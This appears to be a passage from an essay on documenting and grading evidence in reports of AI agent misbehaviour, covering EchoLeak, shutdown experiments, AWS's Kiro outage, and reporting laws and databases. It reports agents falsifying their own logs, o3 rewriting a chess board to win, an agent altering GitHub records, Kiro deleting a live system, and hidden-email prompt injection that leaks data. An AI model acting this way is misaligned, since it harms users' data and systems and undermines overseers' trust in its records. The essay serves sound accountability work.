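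Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would pass on confidential data without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor, and Copilot's failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error is unclear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and obeyed it anyway. These problems would need different fixes, and investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning traces to tell which one occurred.

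To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want activity logs of all inputs and outputs for each part of the agent, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools the agent used. A public report would include the exact model version and settings, a description of the tools, and the logs with sensitive parts removed. The developer would keep the complete logs for investigators.

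This would have answered most of the questions about the Matplotlib attack, but the framework is based on the assumption that the agent's behaviour is what needs explaining. Investigators using it would record an order from the operator as a user prompt, one contextual factor among many. When a hidden operator is possible, they should find out whether there was an order before they ask why the agent went wrong. They also can't assume that the logs are accurate, since OpenAI's agents falsified entries in some of their own logs.

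### What the ape-language studies lacked

Even a complete explanation of one incident doesn't show how often agents behave that way. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has studied this frequency with methods as weak as those of the ape-language studies. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and this became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Her trainers had not worked out how often two signs would fit together by chance.

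Summerfield and colleagues argue that many claims about scheming depend on anecdotes, that many experiments lack a proper comparison, that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and that researchers often describe what a model wants or knows without having shown that it wants or knows anything. In one chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and the critics accept that this is cheating. But the study also defined unexpected moves as cheating, and a model may make them because it plays badly.

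One suggested comparison for shutdown experiments is to give the same model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on. They could also test it on recommending one dessert while knowing that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about dessert, the shutdown result reflects contradictory instructions rather than self-preservation.

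The critics also compare a single observation of scheming to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out. The call could be cheating or an honest mistake, and only a pattern of such calls would show which. They are right that judging the player's tendencies takes a pattern, but good camera footage of one serve is enough to establish that the ball was in. Similarly, a good record of one incident can establish what an agent did.

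Summerfield and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. A year later, the Hugging Face intrusion provided stronger evidence of undirected misbehaviour than the experiments they criticise. They also mistakenly wrote that the prompts and transcript of the TaskRabbit test were not public, although ARC had already posted a transcript. Because careful critics can miss a transcript, a report should link to it beside the claim.

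### Stating the human share in mathematics

Researchers at Google DeepMind have addressed a similar problem in mathematics, where the ideas in a proof may come from a person, a program or both. They classify each result as primarily human, a collaboration or essentially autonomous, and rate its importance on a separate scale from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark). By their own rating, the company's agent Aletheia autonomously solved one Erdős problem with minor novelty and four with negligible novelty. A single combined scale could easily lead readers to think a result was important because the AI produced it alone.

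For several of their papers they also provide an interaction card, which lists in order what people asked and what the AI returned, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. One card shows that Aletheia supplied the outline and main ideas of a proof, and that two mathematicians then worked out the details and found simpler proofs. Readers would have learned more from a card for the 2025 espionage campaign, listing what people decided at each stage, than from the figure "80 to 90%".

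The team was stricter with FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026. They pasted in the problems unaltered and decided in advance how to filter the answers, so nobody had to intervene. They ran two versions of Aletheia, and most of the experts they consulted judged that one solved four problems and the other five. The headline figure of six counts a problem as solved if either version solved it, which readers can see because the team published both sets of results. According to the same researchers, OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided its own model on these problems but did not disclose what the guidance was.

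Incidents are harder to document than proofs. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, and mathematicians seldom incriminate themselves by publishing their prompts.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, found that a person could step in at one or more points in 21 of the 24 systems. It puts a "(c)" next to any level of autonomy that a system's makers claimed but nobody outside had checked. Incident reports could use a similar mark.

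### What the report should contain

These proposals and the earlier cases suggest ten things that a report of agent misbehaviour should include:

1. The exact model and version, and the software that ran it. Nobody can repeat a test on the right model without this. The public still doesn't know which model wrote the attack on Shambaugh.
2. The standing instructions, word for word, with the dates of any changes. A summary can leave out a line that mattered, such as the one in AISI's prompt about not giving up.
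3. Every message from a person during the period, including approvals. A reply as short as "yes" can turn an agent's proposal into a person's decision. The messages can also clear people. Ezell and colleagues mention a user who asked an agent to connect to another computer and walked away. The agent went on to make changes that left the computer unusable.
4. The agent's permissions: what it could reach, publish, spend or delete, which actions needed approval, and which safeguards were off. Getting around a restriction is different behaviour from using access that somebody left open.
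5. Records held by someone other than the operator, such as the company that supplied the model, the website where the agent posted, or the victim. Operators can edit their own logs, and so can some agents.
6. The number of runs, and how this case came to light. Ten bad runs in 122 is a different finding from ten in a million, and a viral case is one that many people chose to share.
7. Rival explanations, with the evidence against each. These should include an order from a person, text that a person wrote, standing instructions that called for the act, an ordinary mistake, and an agent that believed it was in a simulation. Evidence that fits a rival equally well, as Rathbun's 59 hours of activity fit a single order, doesn't count against it.
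8. Attempts to reproduce the behaviour, including failures. Repeating the same set-up gives a rate, and changing one thing at a time shows what matters, as in Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5's transcript. If the behaviour doesn't recur, it may simply be rare.
9. Outside review and its limits: which records the reviewers saw, who chose those records, who paid, and who could cut the text.
10. Dated corrections on the original page, with the earlier wording. People go on quoting old pages, and a silent edit hides what an organisation first believed.

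A short news story can't include all this, but it can link to it. If the dispute is about whether a person gave an order, the messages and the outside records matter most. A claim about how often agents misbehave depends more on the number of runs and the attempts to reproduce the behaviour.

### Three grades of wording

A report's wording should match its evidence. A claim that an agent acted alone is "reported" if it depends on someone's word, or on evidence that would look much the same if a person had directed the agent. It is "consistent with unaided action" if good records show that the agent carried out the act and there is no sign that anyone ordered it, but nobody independent of the operator has checked what people told the agent. It is "established" if someone independent of the operator has examined the agent's instructions and messages closely enough to rule out an order, and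 these match records that the operator could not have edited.

A report should grade each claim separately by how well the evidence supports it. In the Matplotlib case, "an agent published the attack" deserves a higher grade than "nobody told it to". Claims that a person was behind an act need grading too. For example, people who said that workers in the Philippines were driving Waymo's taxis needed to give evidence.

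| | Moltbook's viral posts | Matplotlib attack | Typical screenshot on X | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and version | Mostly unknown | One of several | Often only a product name | One named, one unreleased | Public |
| Standing instructions | Site's file public, owners' files private | Public, but only from the operator | Missing | Investigators saw them | Public |
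| Human messages | Missing | A few, from the operator | Only what the user shows | Investigators saw nearly all the relevant transcripts | AISI has them |
| Permissions | Mostly unknown | Partly known | Usually missing | Known | Known |
| Outside records | A database that outsiders could edit | GitHub's, for actions only | None, or a shared link | Hugging Face's logs | GitHub's, which the agent partly altered |
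| Runs and selection | A few posts out of a huge number | One attack, unknown number of rejections | Unknown | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | 10 of 122 runs |
| Rival explanations | A timing test with an unknown error rate | Three, with odds | Little evidence against them | No sign of an order, motive unclear | Faulty prompt considered, agent's beliefs unclear |
| Reproduction | None | None | Rare | None by the investigators | Several runs, not all independent |
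| Outside review | Of public data only | None of the operator's records | None | Yes, within OpenAI's limits | Planned as of August |
| Corrections and updates | A revised timing study | Later posts by Shambaugh | Rare | Fuller report in August | Further tests in September |
| Grade for "nobody ordered it" | Reported | Consistent with unaided action | Reported | Established | Consistent with unaided action |

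The grades describe what outsiders have checked, so AISI's may look harsh given that there is no reason to suspect its staff of ordering an attack on a GitHub project. It would rise once a reviewer such as METR had confirmed AISI's transcripts. The middle grade covers cases of very different strength, so authors should add a probability where they can, as Shambaugh did with his 75%. Moltbook's low grade does not show whether people prompted the posts.

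### What laws and databases ask about people

The main reporting laws require less information than this about what people told an agent. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to report incidents that cause death or other serious harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider therefore has to decide what the user did before it knows whether it must report, and it has an incentive to blame the user. That paragraph of the guidance sets no standard of evidence for the decision.

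A later passage on preserving evidence is more helpful. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's examples include modifying log files and disabling monitoring tools. The normal deadline for reporting is 15 days, and a provider can send an incomplete report first. But according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

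The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as such a breach. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, which asked for the "chain of events" and a root cause analysis, including the factors behind the model's outputs. Those factors would include a person's instructions, although the draft's wording doesn't mention them.

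California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Its definitions depend partly on what people did. One kind of catastrophic risk involves a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model's deception of its developer doesn't count as an incident if it happened in a test designed to elicit deception. But the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

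New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which it defined to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Applying that test requires seeing the user's request, but the bill required a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a plain description. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Matplotlib attack would probably fall outside all these laws, because it harmed one person's reputation and injured nobody.

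Public databases cover such cases. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to record allegations without ruling on them, to avoid untraceable screenshots, and to call something an agent only when evidence of what it did supports the term. They also tell editors to state admitted events directly and to use words such as "allegedly" only for what is in dispute. The database's title for the Matplotlib case breaks that rule by using "Allegedly".

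The database has fields for the developer, the deployer and the system, but none for prompts, human messages or logs. Editors could still mention human help in the description, which is usually about 500 characters long. For example, "Researchers suggested hiring the worker and operated the website for the model" would fit, since it is under 100 characters.

Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, goes further in its *Agent Incident Registry* by recording how autonomous the agent was and who acted. Each entry needs a source that staff have retrieved and an exact quotation from it. This proves that the source made the claim, but not that the claim is true. For example, Colonel Hamilton was quoted exactly when he said "It killed the operator", but no operator had been killed. Enkrypt AI cautions that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

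### Amazon's outage and the opposite error

A company can also attribute to a person a decision that its agent may have made. In mid-December 2025, a system that customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to manage their costs was down for 13 hours. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company's reply that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

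Both accounts could be partly true. Someone may have given Kiro more access than it should have had, and Kiro may then have chosen to delete the system. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If that check was on, somebody approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request. If it was off, an engineer might have asked Kiro to fix a minor fault and learned of the deletion only afterwards. In that case, Kiro would have decided to delete the system, even though the engineer had also made a mistake about permissions.

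Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reproduces the full statement in which Amazon argued that misconfigured access can cause incidents with any developer tool, whether or not it uses AI. This is true, but it covers only the access. If an ordinary script deletes a system, engineers can find the line where somebody wrote that command, whereas an agent may issue the command without anyone having told it to.

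Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to prefer an explanation that cleared the product. It also wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The prompts, permissions, approvals and log of commands would show who chose the deletion. Without them, "user error, not AI" deserves no better grade than "reported", and neither does the Financial Times' account from unnamed people. (The remedy was sensible either way. The Decoder notes that AWS made peer review mandatory after the incidents.)

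A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or hidden something embarrassing, and a dated note giving the reason would have helped readers tell which.

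### Speed, privacy, cost and lies

Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI abilities, unlike those of apes, change every few months, so a slow and careful study may come out too late to matter. A company under attack has even less time, but it can add a grade in one sentence. On July 16 Hugging Face could have written that software had carried out the intrusion and that the company did not know whether a person was directing it. That would have warned others just as quickly as the phrase "driven, end to end", and the company could have raised the grade once the investigators had reported.

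Summerfield and colleagues argue against accepting weaker evidence of scheming, as some people would because missing it could be catastrophic. They say this invites bias and damages the credibility of the whole field. Lowering the standard also confuses believing a claim with taking precautions, which can be justified on weaker evidence. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of noticing suspicious traffic, long before it knew what had happened, and did not have to exaggerate its evidence to justify this.

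Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because an agent's logs may contain passwords, medical details or other people's emails. Ezell and colleagues would publish a redacted copy and give investigators the full one. A dishonest operator could redact an instruction it had given the agent, so someone independent should check the redacted passages. The operator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full log on the first day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. This would expose later edits, but not a log that was false from the start.

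Keeping records costs money, and companies also delete them for privacy reasons. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Under agreements with some approved customers, the company kept nothing. Rathbun's operator came forward about six days after the attack, so a quick request could have saved the records at any company with a 30-day policy. Longer storage makes most sense for agents that can do the most damage, such as those with access to their users' accounts.

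A full investigation like the one at OpenAI takes far more work. Nobody could do that for every screenshot on X, and a volunteer like Shambaugh should not have to do any of it. The operator and the model's supplier hold the records, so they should do most of the work.

Operators may also lie, and one who ordered an attack has a strong motive to say that the agent thought of it. The model supplier's records could expose the lie, but there will be none if the operator ran the model on their own computer. An honest operator who kept no logs will then get the same grade as a liar, which is unfair, but readers cannot tell the two apart.
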